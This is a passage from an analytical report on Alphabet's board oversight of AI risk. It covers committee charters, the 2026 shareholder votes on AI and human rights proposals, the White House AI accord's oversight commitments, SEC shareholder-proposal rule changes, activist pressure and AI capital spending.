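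| Outside checks | Independent auditors report directly to the committee | May hire advisers, but doesn't have to |

The new committee met only once in 2025, but Alphabet didn't adopt the committee's charter until October 22, so it existed for only ten weeks of that year. The single meeting is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it would be over a full year. Alphabet normally publishes meeting counts in its proxy statement, so the 2026 figure should appear in spring 2027.

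Kohler noted in *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight* that few boards have a separate risk committee. Having one gives legal and operational risks their own agenda, so directors no longer have to split a meeting between those risks and the company's accounts.

But the change brought in no new people. Ferguson, Chávez and Washington now have two sets of responsibilities, and Washington also chairs the pay committee. If she held all these posts throughout 2025, she had 27 board and committee meetings that year while also working as a senior executive at Salesforce. Hennessy and Arnold, the two professors among the independent directors, belong to neither risk committee, though they may attend the meetings.

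The charter also doesn't make clear whether the new committee is responsible for overseeing AI risk. The committee is not responsible for risks that the full board oversees directly, and Alphabet has told shareholders that the full board oversees AI. It has also said that the committee helps with AI-related risks "as needed". This most likely means that the committee may examine dangerous models but has no standing duty to look for them.

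Alphabet also removed some specific subjects from the charters when it divided the work. A shareholder proposal published by ICCR (2023), a coalition of religious and other investors, quotes the earlier Audit and Compliance Committee's responsibilities, which included data privacy, sustainability, and civil and human rights. AI was not on that list either, so Alphabet did not withdraw an existing duty to oversee it. But the company dropped the human rights wording, which critics could have used to argue that a committee had to examine harmful uses of AI.

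Alphabet was still publishing the October 2025 version of both charters in mid-2026.

### The proposal to write AI into a charter

Some shareholders tried to make this responsibility explicit at the June 2026 meeting. The pension plan of the United Church of Canada, represented by the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), led Proposal 12, which asked the board to add AI, including its risks to the human rights of users and others, to the Audit Committee's charter. The committee would have reviewed how Alphabet carries out its AI policies and discussed significant matters with the full board.

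In SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a campaign document filed with the SEC, the investors argued that Alphabet's October 2025 changes had removed human rights from the charter just as the company was spending far more on AI. Capital expenditure, mostly on technical infrastructure, had risen from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. Alphabet had warned in its annual report that unintended consequences of its AI tools could harm human rights.

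SHARE also asked whether the directors had known about Google's decision in February 2025 to drop its list of prohibited AI uses. The question matters because the decision affected the company's reputation and its work with governments. Shareholders could hold the directors responsible if they approved the decision, but if the directors learned about it from the press, the board's oversight of AI policy was weaker than Alphabet suggests. The company's reply to the proposal did not address the question.

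The investors compared Alphabet with other large companies. They cited a finding by Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, that 63% of S&P 100 companies had made a specific committee responsible for AI. According to SHARE, the charter of Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee includes responsible AI, and the charter of Meta's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee includes generative AI. Accenture's Audit Committee must discuss AI as one of the company's main risks.

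At Meta, a board committee has written responsibility for AI even though Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so a company can assign that responsibility without its founder giving up control. Meta's and Microsoft's directors may not examine models more carefully than Alphabet's, however, because a committee can have AI in its charter and still spend little time on it.

Alphabet's board gave three main reasons for opposing the proposal. It said that all ten directors already share responsibility for AI and discuss it regularly at full meetings. It also argued that broad charters let committees be "nimble and flexible" as new risks appear, and it described the directors' expertise in technology and risk management as "unmatched".

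There is a reasonable case for involving the whole board. AI affects nearly everything Google sells, so a decision to hold back Gemini would be too important to leave to three directors. Hennessy and Arnold would also miss part of the discussion if it took place in a committee they do not sit on.

But a committee can have a written duty to oversee AI risk while the full board remains responsible for it. Alphabet's full board is responsible for the company's finances, and it still has an Audit Committee to examine them in detail. The proposal also would not have made the committees less flexible, because both charters already allow them to take on subjects that are not listed.

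The argument from expertise is weaker still, because a board needs expertise among the directors who are supposed to question the company's leaders. Alphabet pointed in particular to the perspective of "our co-founders and CEO". Page, Brin and Pichai probably understand the company's AI better than any other director, but Pichai runs the company, and Page and Brin control the election of directors.

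The public record supports SHARE on the main factual dispute. Neither charter mentions AI, and no committee has a published duty to review it regularly. The board hasn't said how often the directors discussed dangerous capabilities or what they decided, so shareholders can't tell whether it oversees AI well in practice.

The proposal had flaws. It would have given oversight of AI to the Audit Committee just after Alphabet had moved legal, policy and reputational risks elsewhere, although the same three directors would have done the work either way. It also focused on human rights, which cover surveillance and discrimination more obviously than the risk of a model helping someone build a weapon. It would not have given the committee any new power to delay a product.

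Proposal 12 received only 3.73% of the votes. Support among outside shareholders was an estimated 11.5%, so the proposal would have failed even without the founders' votes. Most large investors either accepted the board's argument or did not think the change was worth supporting. But almost half of the US investors in the Glass Lewis survey wanted AI oversight written into a charter or similar document. The survey may have counted a small fund and a very large one equally, whereas the larger fund would have more votes at a shareholder meeting.

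Founder control may matter more for whether shareholders can bring a proposal back. Under SEC rules, a company can usually exclude a proposal that closely resembles one that recently failed to reach 5% of the vote, and the founders' votes count towards that total. Proposal 12 would have reached 5% on the estimated outside vote but fell short on the official count, so Alphabet can probably keep a similar proposal off the ballot in 2027.

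The investors behind Proposal 12 must have written it after Alphabet created the Risk and Compliance Committee, since they complained in it about the October 2025 charters. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal had already succeeded in one respect because Alphabet created the committee before the vote, but the dates do not support this.

### What Google promised at the White House

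On September 29, 2026, less than four months after that vote, Pichai signed a promise on Google's behalf to give a board committee responsibility for AI controls. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence also carries the signatures of President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four kinds of oversight, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes from the document:

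- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that carries out its own assessment;
- an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from the internal teams and outside evaluators, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

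The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. The accord deals more directly with catastrophic risks than Proposal 12 did. It also gives the board committee a more active role, since directors are supposed to make sure that problems get fixed, while the proposal would have had them review and discuss AI policies. Fixing a serious flaw that testers found shortly before a release could require a delay.

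The accord gives nobody the power to make Google keep the promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the signatories face no penalties and no federal agency supervises them, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* raised the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks its public commitments. The commission would find it easier to bring such a case over a missing auditor than over a vague promise to develop AI responsibly, but it would still need a legal basis.

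Pichai compared the new processes to the financial controls that large companies use, according to Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). But the accord lacks the safeguards that apply to Alphabet's financial audits. Alphabet's Audit Committee appoints and pays the company's financial auditors, who report directly to it. The auditors cannot provide certain other services, such as designing Alphabet's financial information systems, because they would then be checking their own work. They also follow professional standards that Alphabet did not write.

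The accord has no comparable rules on who chooses the AI auditor or what other work the auditor may do for the company. It also doesn't prescribe a common testing method, as Kumari noted in *US AI accord*. The companies are supposed to develop standards together. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were already planning their own standards body without government oversight. If Google's managers choose the auditor and help write the tests, the board committee will need to look closely at both before relying on the results.

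Google has since accepted some deadlines. After officials met the signatories on December 3, the White House said the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They would also "aim" to have a board committee meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google could therefore hire its auditor before the committee that oversees the audit has met.

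Alphabet does not appear to have announced which directors will do this work or who the auditor will be. It already partners with outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, and could ask one of them to do the audit. Pichai signed for Google, but the independent directors would presumably have to come from Alphabet's board.

The Risk and Compliance Committee is the obvious choice to oversee AI safety. All three members are independent, and Alphabet could give them the task without appointing anyone new or amending the charter, which allows the board to add subjects. That would satisfy the wording of the accord, but the three directors already oversee the company's accounts and legal risks, and none has a published background in AI safety.

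## Shareholder proposals on AI and human rights

Several proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot concerned AI or human rights. Proposal 12 would have added AI to a committee's charter. Other investors requested reports on misinformation, training data, water use and how governments use Google's cloud services. They could put these requests to every voting shareholder because SEC Rule 14a-8 requires companies to include qualifying proposals in their proxy statements. In September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule.

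### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Shareholders need only a small stake to file a proposal. They must have held voting stock worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Alphabet's Class C shares have no votes and do not count, so an employee who owns only Class C shares cannot file. Each person may submit one proposal per meeting, and the request and supporting argument together may not exceed 500 words. The company distributes the proposal with its own ballot materials, so the filer does not have to contact other shareholders separately.

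A company may exclude a shareholder proposal if it shows that one of 13 grounds applies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). The most important ground for AI is "ordinary business", which protects management's control over day-to-day decisions. Alphabet could probably use it to exclude a request to postpone a particular Gemini model, while a request for a report on a broad risk would be harder to exclude. In 2026, Alphabet made an ordinary-business argument against a proposed report on how US immigration policy affects its operations, but still printed the proposal.

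A company can also exclude a proposal if similar ones have received too little support. A subject that shareholders have voted on once in the past five years needs to have received at least 5% support to return. The threshold rises to 15% after two votes and 25% after three or more. The company can keep a proposal that falls short off the ballot for about three years.

At Alphabet, these thresholds are much harder to reach than they look because Class B votes count towards the total. At the 2026 turnout, a proposal that every Class B holder opposed would need about 15% of the other votes to reach 5% of the total, about 46% to reach 15%, and 77% to reach 25%.

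Even a proposal that passed would normally not bind the directors. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company's business, so to avoid exclusion, filers phrase their proposals as requests.

### How the SEC stopped settling disputes

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a "no-action letter", an assurance that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company excluded it. Companies and filers generally accepted the staff's answer as final.

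In November 2025, SEC staff stopped judging most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Instead, they would send a "no objection" letter to any company that declared it had a proper basis for exclusion, without checking its reasoning. In August 2026, they ended those letters too. Companies must still notify the SEC and the proposal's filer at least 80 days before filing the final proxy statement, according to Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026).

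A shareholder who disagrees with a company's decision to exclude a proposal now has to sue. Investors brought six such cases in the 2026 season, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). In one, New York pension funds sued AT&T for leaving out a proposal on workforce diversity data, and AT&T soon agreed to include it. Investors submitted 627 proposals to US companies that season, 19% fewer than in 2025, and proposals on social issues fell by about a third. A&O Shearman suggests that filers moved to governance proposals because companies were less likely to exclude those proposals.

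Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, took the small number of lawsuits, six, as a sign that companies and filers could manage without the agency's staff. But a small religious fund may drop a good proposal rather than pay for a federal lawsuit, so the low number is weak evidence that companies excluded the right proposals.

Atkins has also questioned whether non-binding proposals are a proper subject for a shareholder vote under state law. If they were not, companies could exclude nearly every proposal investors have filed at Alphabet. The SEC (2026) reported that no company asked its staff to endorse an exclusion on that ground in the 2026 season.

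The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) argues for abolishing the rule on the grounds that state law and each company's governing documents should determine the role of shareholder proposals. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) says that the commissioners, all Republican appointees, will probably approve the plan and that opponents may sue. The public comment period ended on November 20. On December 1, in *Lobby Day* (2026), the shareholder campaigner James McRitchie was still urging Congress to oppose the change. The current rule will probably still apply to Alphabet's 2027 meeting.

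Without the federal shareholder proposal rule, an investor could still raise a proposal at the meeting but would generally have to prepare and distribute separate materials to win votes, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*. The company could also vote against the proposal on behalf of shareholders who had sent in their proxies, unless they ticked a box to prevent it. Alphabet's outside shareholders could not add a replacement for the rule to the company's bylaws if the founders opposed it.

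A proposal that is not in the proxy statement can receive almost no support. At Alphabet's 2025 meeting, a shareholder presented one about preloading AI apps on Android, which received 342 votes in favor and 12.5 billion against, according to Alphabet. A proposal on AI data that was in the proxy statement received 1.5 billion votes in favor at the same meeting. The Android proposal may have been less popular anyway, but most investors vote before the meeting and would not have seen it on their proxy cards.

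### Four years of results

The table covers the main proposals on AI and human rights from 2023 to 2026. The official results for 2023 to 2025 are based on the vote counts Alphabet published after each meeting. Those counts do not name the filers.

The estimated outside vote leaves out Class B shares. The 2026 estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. Estimates for earlier years use the same method with the next available count of Class B shares, and are slightly too low because the number of Class B shares has been falling.

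| Year | Request | Lead filer | Official support | Estimated outside vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | – | 17.8% | 54% |
| 2023 | Disclosures about algorithms | – | 17.0% | 52% |
| 2023 | Human rights assessment of data centre locations | – | 13.0% | 40% |
| 2023 | Report on reproductive rights and data privacy | – | 7.0% | 21% |
| 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | – | 18.5% | 58% |
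| 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 17.6% | 55% |
| 2024 | AI principles and board oversight | – | 7.4% | 23% |
| 2025 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | – | 14.3% | 43% |
| 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data | – | 12.3% | 37% |
| 2025 | Report on human rights checks in conflict-affected and high-risk areas | – | 4.5% | 14% |
| 2025 | Report on discrimination by generative AI | – | 0.5% | 1% |
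| 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| 2026 | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| 2026 | Report on data privacy and government use of cloud services | Zevin Asset Management | 6.01% | 18.5% |
| 2026 | AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | SHARE | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| 2026 | Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.50% | 4.6% |

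Reuters gave a lower figure, 11.9%, for independent support for the 2025 proposal on conflict-affected areas, probably because the calculation excluded only the votes of founders and other insiders rather than all Class B votes.

Four of the proposals from 2023 and 2024 have estimated support above 50% when Class B votes are excluded, so they might have passed without those votes. This depends on how the smaller Class B holders voted. If Page and Brin cast the only Class B votes, and held about as many shares then as in 2026, roughly 41% to 45% of the other votes supported the four proposals.

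Support for AI proposals has fallen. The misinformation proposal lost almost half its official support between 2024 and 2026, and the one on AI-driven advertising lost about four percentage points in a year. Support for equal voting stayed at around 31% over the same period, so the founders' share of the vote cannot explain the decline.

The votes are not fully comparable because the filers changed some of the wording. In 2024 the misinformation proposal called for a report on risks, but by 2026 Vancity wanted a third party to assess what more Alphabet could do. Some investors may also have decided that Alphabet's published reports on AI were good enough. Politics may have added pressure, since a December 2025 executive order asked the SEC to look at curbing environmental and social proposals, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8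 Reform*.

Alphabet can probably keep all four of the 2026 AI proposals off its next ballot. The data proposal has now had two votes and missed the 15% threshold that applies after a second vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that the proposal can return in 2027, but only because the paper applies that threshold after three years instead of two votes. The misinformation proposal also falls short of 15% if the 2024 version counts as the same subject, and the charter and water proposals did not reach 5%.

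The proposal on government use of cloud services received more than 5% of the vote, so shareholders could resubmit it unless Alphabet successfully argues that it repeats the 2025 proposal on conflict-affected areas.

### The campaign over government use of Google Cloud

Zevin Asset Management, a sustainable investment firm in Boston, led the most organised of the 2026 campaigns. It filed Proposal 11 on behalf of two clients, Denise and Gerald Bergman, with 34 co-filers. The filers wanted the board to report on how gaps in Alphabet's controls could let customers use its products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting, and to recommend ways to reduce those risks.

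The resolution named Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google's policies prohibit customers from using its cloud services to violate people's legal rights or cause serious harm. The filers argued that Google had accepted contract terms limiting its power to enforce those policies.

In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), a campaign document filed with the SEC, Zevin Asset Management added US immigration enforcement and Google's expansion in Saudi Arabia to its concerns. The firm argued that contracts mattered more after Google dropped its list of prohibited AI uses in 2025, because investors could no longer point to a fixed limit on what the company would sell.

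Zevin Asset Management's evidence was uneven. It relied on press reports for its claims about the Nimbus contract. It also listed Project Maven among Alphabet's high-risk customers, citing an April 2018 article, although Google announced later that spring that it would let the Maven contract expire.

After Alphabet opposed the proposal, 42 organisations and 14 individuals signed a letter requesting a meeting with management, which Reuters reported on April 29. The signatories together managed $1.15 trillion but held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet stock, or 0.05% of the company.

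Investors wanted to know whether Alphabet's government contracts let it intervene or cancel if the risks grew. In *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), Marcela Pinilla, Zevin's director of sustainable investing, said investors also wanted to know whether Google could see how governments used its technology once they had access.

Lauren Compere, head of stewardship at the asset manager Boston Common, said Alphabet had refused to engage. She said the investors had offered "plenty of chances" for individual or small-group talks. Alphabet did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter.

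In its proxy statement, Alphabet says it talks with shareholders throughout the year, including about their proposals. Both accounts could be true if it mostly meets larger investors. Rule 14a-8 requires shareholders who file proposals to say when they can meet the company, but the company does not have to meet them.

The board opposed the proposal, arguing mainly that Alphabet already had strong controls and published enough about them. It pointed out that Google has reported government requests for user information by country since 2010. It said that a risk council oversees how Google Cloud launches products, and that outside firms check the service's security and privacy. It also cited the Risk and Compliance Committee's oversight and called another report "duplicative and an ineffective use of our resources".

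Most of the board's reply concerned government demands for user data, such as emails, which is a different problem from a government renting Google's computers to analyse its own surveillance data. The board did not say whether Google can detect harmful use by a government customer or suspend that customer's service.

Google might have a legitimate reason for not monitoring its customers closely. It promises not to use their data for its own purposes, and a hospital or bank would not want Google's staff searching through its files. But the same privacy makes it harder to tell whether a security agency is breaking the rules. A report could have explained how Google deals with this conflict without revealing contract details.

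The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish civil rights organisation, and its affiliate JLens campaigned against Proposal 11. According to Zevin Asset Management, they said it was designed to stigmatise Alphabet's business with a single country. Zevin replied that the report would cover high-risk customers everywhere. The proposal's text supports Zevin on scope, but the only government contract it named was Nimbus, so the objection had some basis.

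The day before the meeting, Nolan reported that Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, would vote for the proposal. The proposal still received only 6.01% of the votes, or 744 million. Even if the coalition's $2.2 billion of stock had all been Class A, it would have supplied only about 6 million of those votes at June's share price, so nearly all the support came from other investors.

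### How different investors vote

Alphabet's vote totals do not show who cast each vote, but they narrow down how the largest holders could have voted. Only about 26 million votes supported the 2026 proposal on politicised content moderation, so BlackRock's funds cannot have backed it with most of their roughly 357 million Class A shares. SHARE's charter proposal received 461 million votes, so BlackRock probably did not support it either.

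BlackRock holds much of its stock in index funds, which buy shares because they belong to a market index. Their managers can't easily sell Alphabet in protest, so they influence it mainly through votes and private talks. They tend to support changes to shareholder rights more readily than reports on social issues. The equal-voting proposal received at least 2.3 billion more votes than any AI proposal in 2026, and large asset managers probably account for much of that difference.

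Pension and sovereign wealth funds vary more. Some follow written policies on human rights, and Norway's fund was willing to oppose Alphabet's management in public. Others leave voting to the firms that manage their money. The United Church of Canada's pension plan led a proposal itself.

Faith-based investors often file proposals because they see a moral problem as well as a financial one. Mercy Investment Services co-led the equal-voting proposal, and Azzad Asset Management, a Muslim investment firm, joined Zevin's coalition. Azzad's Joshua Brockwell told Nolan that Google's government work could deter talented recruits. These investors usually own too little stock to sway a vote on their own, so they have to persuade much larger funds.

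Conservative groups use the same rule to file proposals for different causes. In 2026 the Heritage Foundation objected to Google's supposed links with the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that keeps a list of hate groups, and the National Center for Public Policy Research wanted a report on ideological bias. Their proposals received 0.21% and 0.16% of the vote, so even most of the outside shareholders who oppose Alphabet's board on other subjects rejected them.

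Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, the two main proxy advisers, publish research and recommend how to vote. Their clients can ignore the advice, but a fund with thousands of shareholder meetings may not have time to study every proposal. A favourable recommendation can therefore win votes from investors who have never heard of the filer.

Many individual shareholders do not vote. If Class B holders voted all their shares in June 2026, the owners of about 31% of Class A shares did not vote on the shareholder proposals. Some of these owners were not represented at the meeting, while others held their shares through a broker and gave no voting instructions.

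At Meta, too, a proposal's official result can be far below its support among outside investors, because of Mark Zuckerberg's votes.

### Why the data proposal did best

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the AI proposal that won the most support in 2026. The proposal was much less partisan than the other conservative proposals on the ballot. The group asked for an annual report on the risks of using data unethically or improperly to build AI, the steps Alphabet takes against them, and how it measures whether those steps work.

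An investor can support this for purely financial reasons. AI developers need huge amounts of text, images and other data, and they may be sued if they take personal information or copyrighted work without permission. The group mentioned both risks, along with the possible misuse of confidential business information. Investors who care about privacy could agree with those who mainly want to avoid legal costs.

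The proposal also left Alphabet's management fairly free to decide how to carry it out. It did not call for an outside assessor, as Vancity's did, or specify which board committee should do the work. Zevin's proposal also asked only for a report but got about half as many votes, possibly because military contracts and Israel divide investors more than copyright does.

These explanations are plausible, but the vote totals cannot prove them. The misinformation proposal received more support in 2024 than the data proposal did in either of its two years, so investors do not always prefer proposals about data. Still, the result suggests that large investors judge a proposal more by its text than by the filer's politics.

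### What a losing proposal can achieve

Filing a proposal can give a shareholder bargaining power before any vote, because the company may agree to a meeting or publish more information if the shareholder withdraws it. The SEC treats this leverage as a reason to abolish Rule 14a-8, which implies that companies sometimes respond to it. The leverage is weaker at Alphabet, where directors need not fear losing their seats over a proposal the founders oppose.

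Mahoney (2026) defends non-binding proposals in *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals*, written on behalf of the Council of Institutional Investors. He calls them a cost-effective way for shareholders to express a collective view and credits them with improving corporate governance over 50 years. The council represents investors who use these proposals, so it is not neutral.

Alphabet sometimes answers a filer's question in its reply. After the Heritage Foundation complained about the Southern Poverty Law Center in a proposal, Alphabet stated that the center was not one of YouTube's "Priority Flaggers", which report videos that may break the rules. The proposal was among the least popular on the ballot, but it led Alphabet to disclose a specific fact that the public could check.

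The AI proposals also led Alphabet to make some claims in its proxy materials. In response to the data proposal, Alphabet said it keeps an auditable record of all its AI models and applications, including where their data came from. US law forbids materially false statements in proxy materials, so investors have more reason to trust this claim than an ordinary advertisement. They can also quote it if regulators later find the record incomplete.

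This information has limited value because Alphabet chooses what to include. The company can say that it tests models extensively without publishing the worst results. Shareholders wanted independent or more detailed reports so they would not have to rely on such general descriptions.

A change in company policy may not last. Alphabet dropped human rights oversight from its committee charters in October 2025 without a shareholder vote. The oversight had been in the charters only since 2020, according to SHARE's proposal.

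### Few proposals address catastrophic risk

Alphabet's shareholders have had little chance to vote on the most extreme dangers of AI. None of the three 2026 proposals on AI data, misinformation and board oversight mentioned models that could help build biological weapons or escape human control. Vancity warned of a different but serious social danger, "epistemic collapse", in which people can no longer tell what is true.

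One reason is that many filers come from older campaigns on privacy, discrimination and war. They also need to persuade fund managers that a problem could cost Alphabet money. A catastrophe could do far more damage than a copyright lawsuit, but a small chance of one is harder to describe in those terms because much of the harm would fall on people who own no Alphabet stock.

An investor could still file a proposal narrow enough to avoid interfering with ordinary business, such as one asking Alphabet to report which dangerous test results must reach the board before a model is released. Outsiders could then see whether the directors have a real opportunity to intervene. But to be resubmitted, the proposal would need about 15% of the outside vote on its first attempt, more than SHARE's charter proposal received.

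## Earnings pressure, activist investors and the cost of AI

Page and Brin can outvote all other shareholders, but they cannot stop them from selling. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, and Alphabet finds it harder to keep staff and raise money. In 2022 and 2023, a hedge fund pressed the company to spend less on employees. By 2026, many investors were worried about how much it was spending on AI.

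### How a falling share price affects Alphabet

No one can buy Alphabet or replace its directors without the founders' agreement. At most other listed companies, a low share price puts managers' jobs at risk, because a rival can buy the company cheaply or an activist investor (a fund that buys shares and campaigns for change) can persuade other shareholders to replace the directors.

Employees would quickly notice a fall in the share price, because they receive much of their pay in Google Stock Units. Someone with $200,000 of unvested units loses $40,000 if the price drops by a fifth. Alphabet must then promise that person more shares or risk seeing them leave for a competitor. Stock-based pay cost the company $24.95 billion in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and competition for AI researchers is pushing costs up. A lasting fall would make it harder to keep both safety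 researchers and the people who make the models more capable.

A lower share price also makes it more expensive to raise money. At the June 2026 offering price, Alphabet had to sell about 28 million Class A shares to raise $10 billion. If the price had been a fifth lower, it would have had to sell 35 million, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

Part of Alphabet executives' pay depends on how the company's shares perform against those of other large companies, and so does their reputation. Pichai answers analysts' questions every quarter, and directors who wonder whether he is still the right chief executive can compare Alphabet's share price with Microsoft's.

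How long the founders can put up with all of this depends on how much Alphabet needs new money and new people.

### TCI's campaign and the job cuts of 2023

On November 15, 2022, Christopher Hohn, who runs the London hedge fund TCI Fund Management, published a letter to Pichai. TCI owned less than 1% of Alphabet. It had been a significant shareholder since 2017 and held more than $6 billion of the stock, according to Fox Business' *Activist investor TCI calls on Google parent Alphabet to slash costs*.

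Hohn wrote that Alphabet had "too many employees" and that each one cost too much, Bloomberg reported. The workforce had grown by 20% a year since 2017. Rapid revenue growth had made this affordable, but in the third quarter of 2022 expenses rose 18% while revenue rose only 6%, according to PYMNTS. TCI also said that former Alphabet executives believed the business could run better with far fewer people.

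On January 20, 2023, Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts, roughly 6% of its workforce. Hohn wrote to Pichai again the same day. Fortune (2023) reported that he was "encouraged" but wanted many more cuts. He pointed out that Alphabet had hired more than 30,000 people in the first nine months of 2022, and suggested a workforce of about 150,000, close to its size at the end of 2021.

Alphabet had started economising before Hohn sent TCI's first letter, so although the job cuts came only nine weeks later, the timing does not show that he caused them. In September 2022 Pichai said he hoped to make the company 20% more efficient, according to Data Center Dynamics. In late October, Alphabet said it would cut hiring by more than half, according to The Irish Times' *Investor TCI urges Alphabet to cut excessive head count and costs* (2022).

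Pichai explained the layoffs by saying that Google had hired for better economic conditions than it now faced. He did not mention TCI in his message to staff. Other technology companies were also cutting jobs. Meta, despite being under founder control, announced 11,000 cuts in November 2022, and Amazon and Microsoft announced about 18,000 and 10,000 in January 2023. According to SmartCompany, Hohn held up these three companies as examples.

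TCI's other demands are a better test of its influence, because fewer of them matched what Alphabet already wanted to do.

| TCI's demand | What happened at Alphabet |
|---|---|
| Fewer employees | About 190,000 at the end of 2022 and 182,500 a year later |
| Lower pay | The median employee earned $310,826 in 2025 |
| A public target for profit margins | The finance chief named none when an analyst asked about financial objectives in February 2026 |
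| More share buybacks | $61.5 billion in 2023, $62.2 billion in 2024 and $45.7 billion in 2025 |
| Smaller losses in Other Bets, including Waymo | Losses rose from $4.4 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025 |

A $2.1 billion charge for staff shares at Waymo accounts for much of the increase in Other Bets' losses. But Alphabet also supplied a significant portion of Waymo's $16 billion funding round in early 2026, the opposite of what Hohn wanted.

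TCI may have affected the timing or size of the 2023 layoffs, or made them easier to justify to the board. But Alphabet mostly complied with TCI's demands where management was already cutting costs and similar companies were too. A Reuters column at the time called the company a "quixotic" target for Hohn, according to FinancialMarket.ro's *Alphabet is under pressure to axe the workforce and other costs*. An activist who wanted Alphabet to release AI models more slowly would have a harder task than Hohn, because management and Alphabet's competitors are both trying to release them faster.

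### How investors reacted to Bard and Gemini 3

In February 2023, less than three weeks after the layoffs, Google was preparing to release Bard, its first rival to ChatGPT. On February 8, Reuters reported that Bard had made a mistake in a Google advertisement. Bard's answer credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken it years earlier. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 8% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion.

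Two different concerns could explain why an error about astronomy led to a fall in the share price that lost investors $100 billion. They may have concluded that Google was rushing out an unreliable product. Or they may have feared that it was moving too slowly and falling behind Microsoft, which had presented a new version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the day before.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on March 21, six weeks after the $100 billion loss in market value. The loss did not lead the company to hold the product back for long.

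Investors reacted much better to Gemini 3, which Google released on November 18, 2025. Alphabet's shares rose about 3% the next day, adding roughly as many dollars to its market value as the Bard mistake had removed, because the company was worth far more by then. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had disclosed its first Alphabet stake a few days earlier, which may also have encouraged buyers.

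Pichai later said that Gemini 3 Pro had been adopted faster than any other model in Google's history. Investors had good commercial reasons to welcome it, and they could read independent comparisons with rival models within hours of its release. They had much less information about whether Google had tested it carefully for dangerous capabilities.

A one-day price change is a crude measure because it shows that investors changed their minds but not why, and part of it may reverse within weeks. Still, these two episodes show that an AI product can move Alphabet's market value by about $100 billion in a day, and every executive deciding on a release will know that.

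### Where the money for AI comes from

Alphabet's AI spending used to worry investors less because the company had plenty of cash left after paying for it. In 2024 and 2025 its free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was over $70 billion a year. By the second quarter of 2026 its capital expenditure, which goes mostly on servers and data centres, was higher than its cash from operations.

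| Period | Cash from operations ($ billion) | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 125.3 | 52.5 | 72.8 |
| 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 |
| January–March 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| April–June 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

In February 2026, Alphabet expected capital expenditure of $175–185 billion that year. It raised the range in April to include an acquisition, and again in July to $195–205 billion. In October it kept that range, and Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, repeated that spending would "increase significantly" in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026).

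Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet had to spend another $63 billion in the last three months of 2026 to reach even the lower end of the range. If its operations brought in as much cash as in the previous quarter, it would be at least $21 billion short.

AI caused only part of the recent shortfall. IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026) explained that Alphabet paid $5.2 billion in the third quarter for a European Commission fine dating from 2018. The company was also building up an inventory of its own AI chips to sell to customers. Without the fine, free cash flow would still have been about negative $4 billion.

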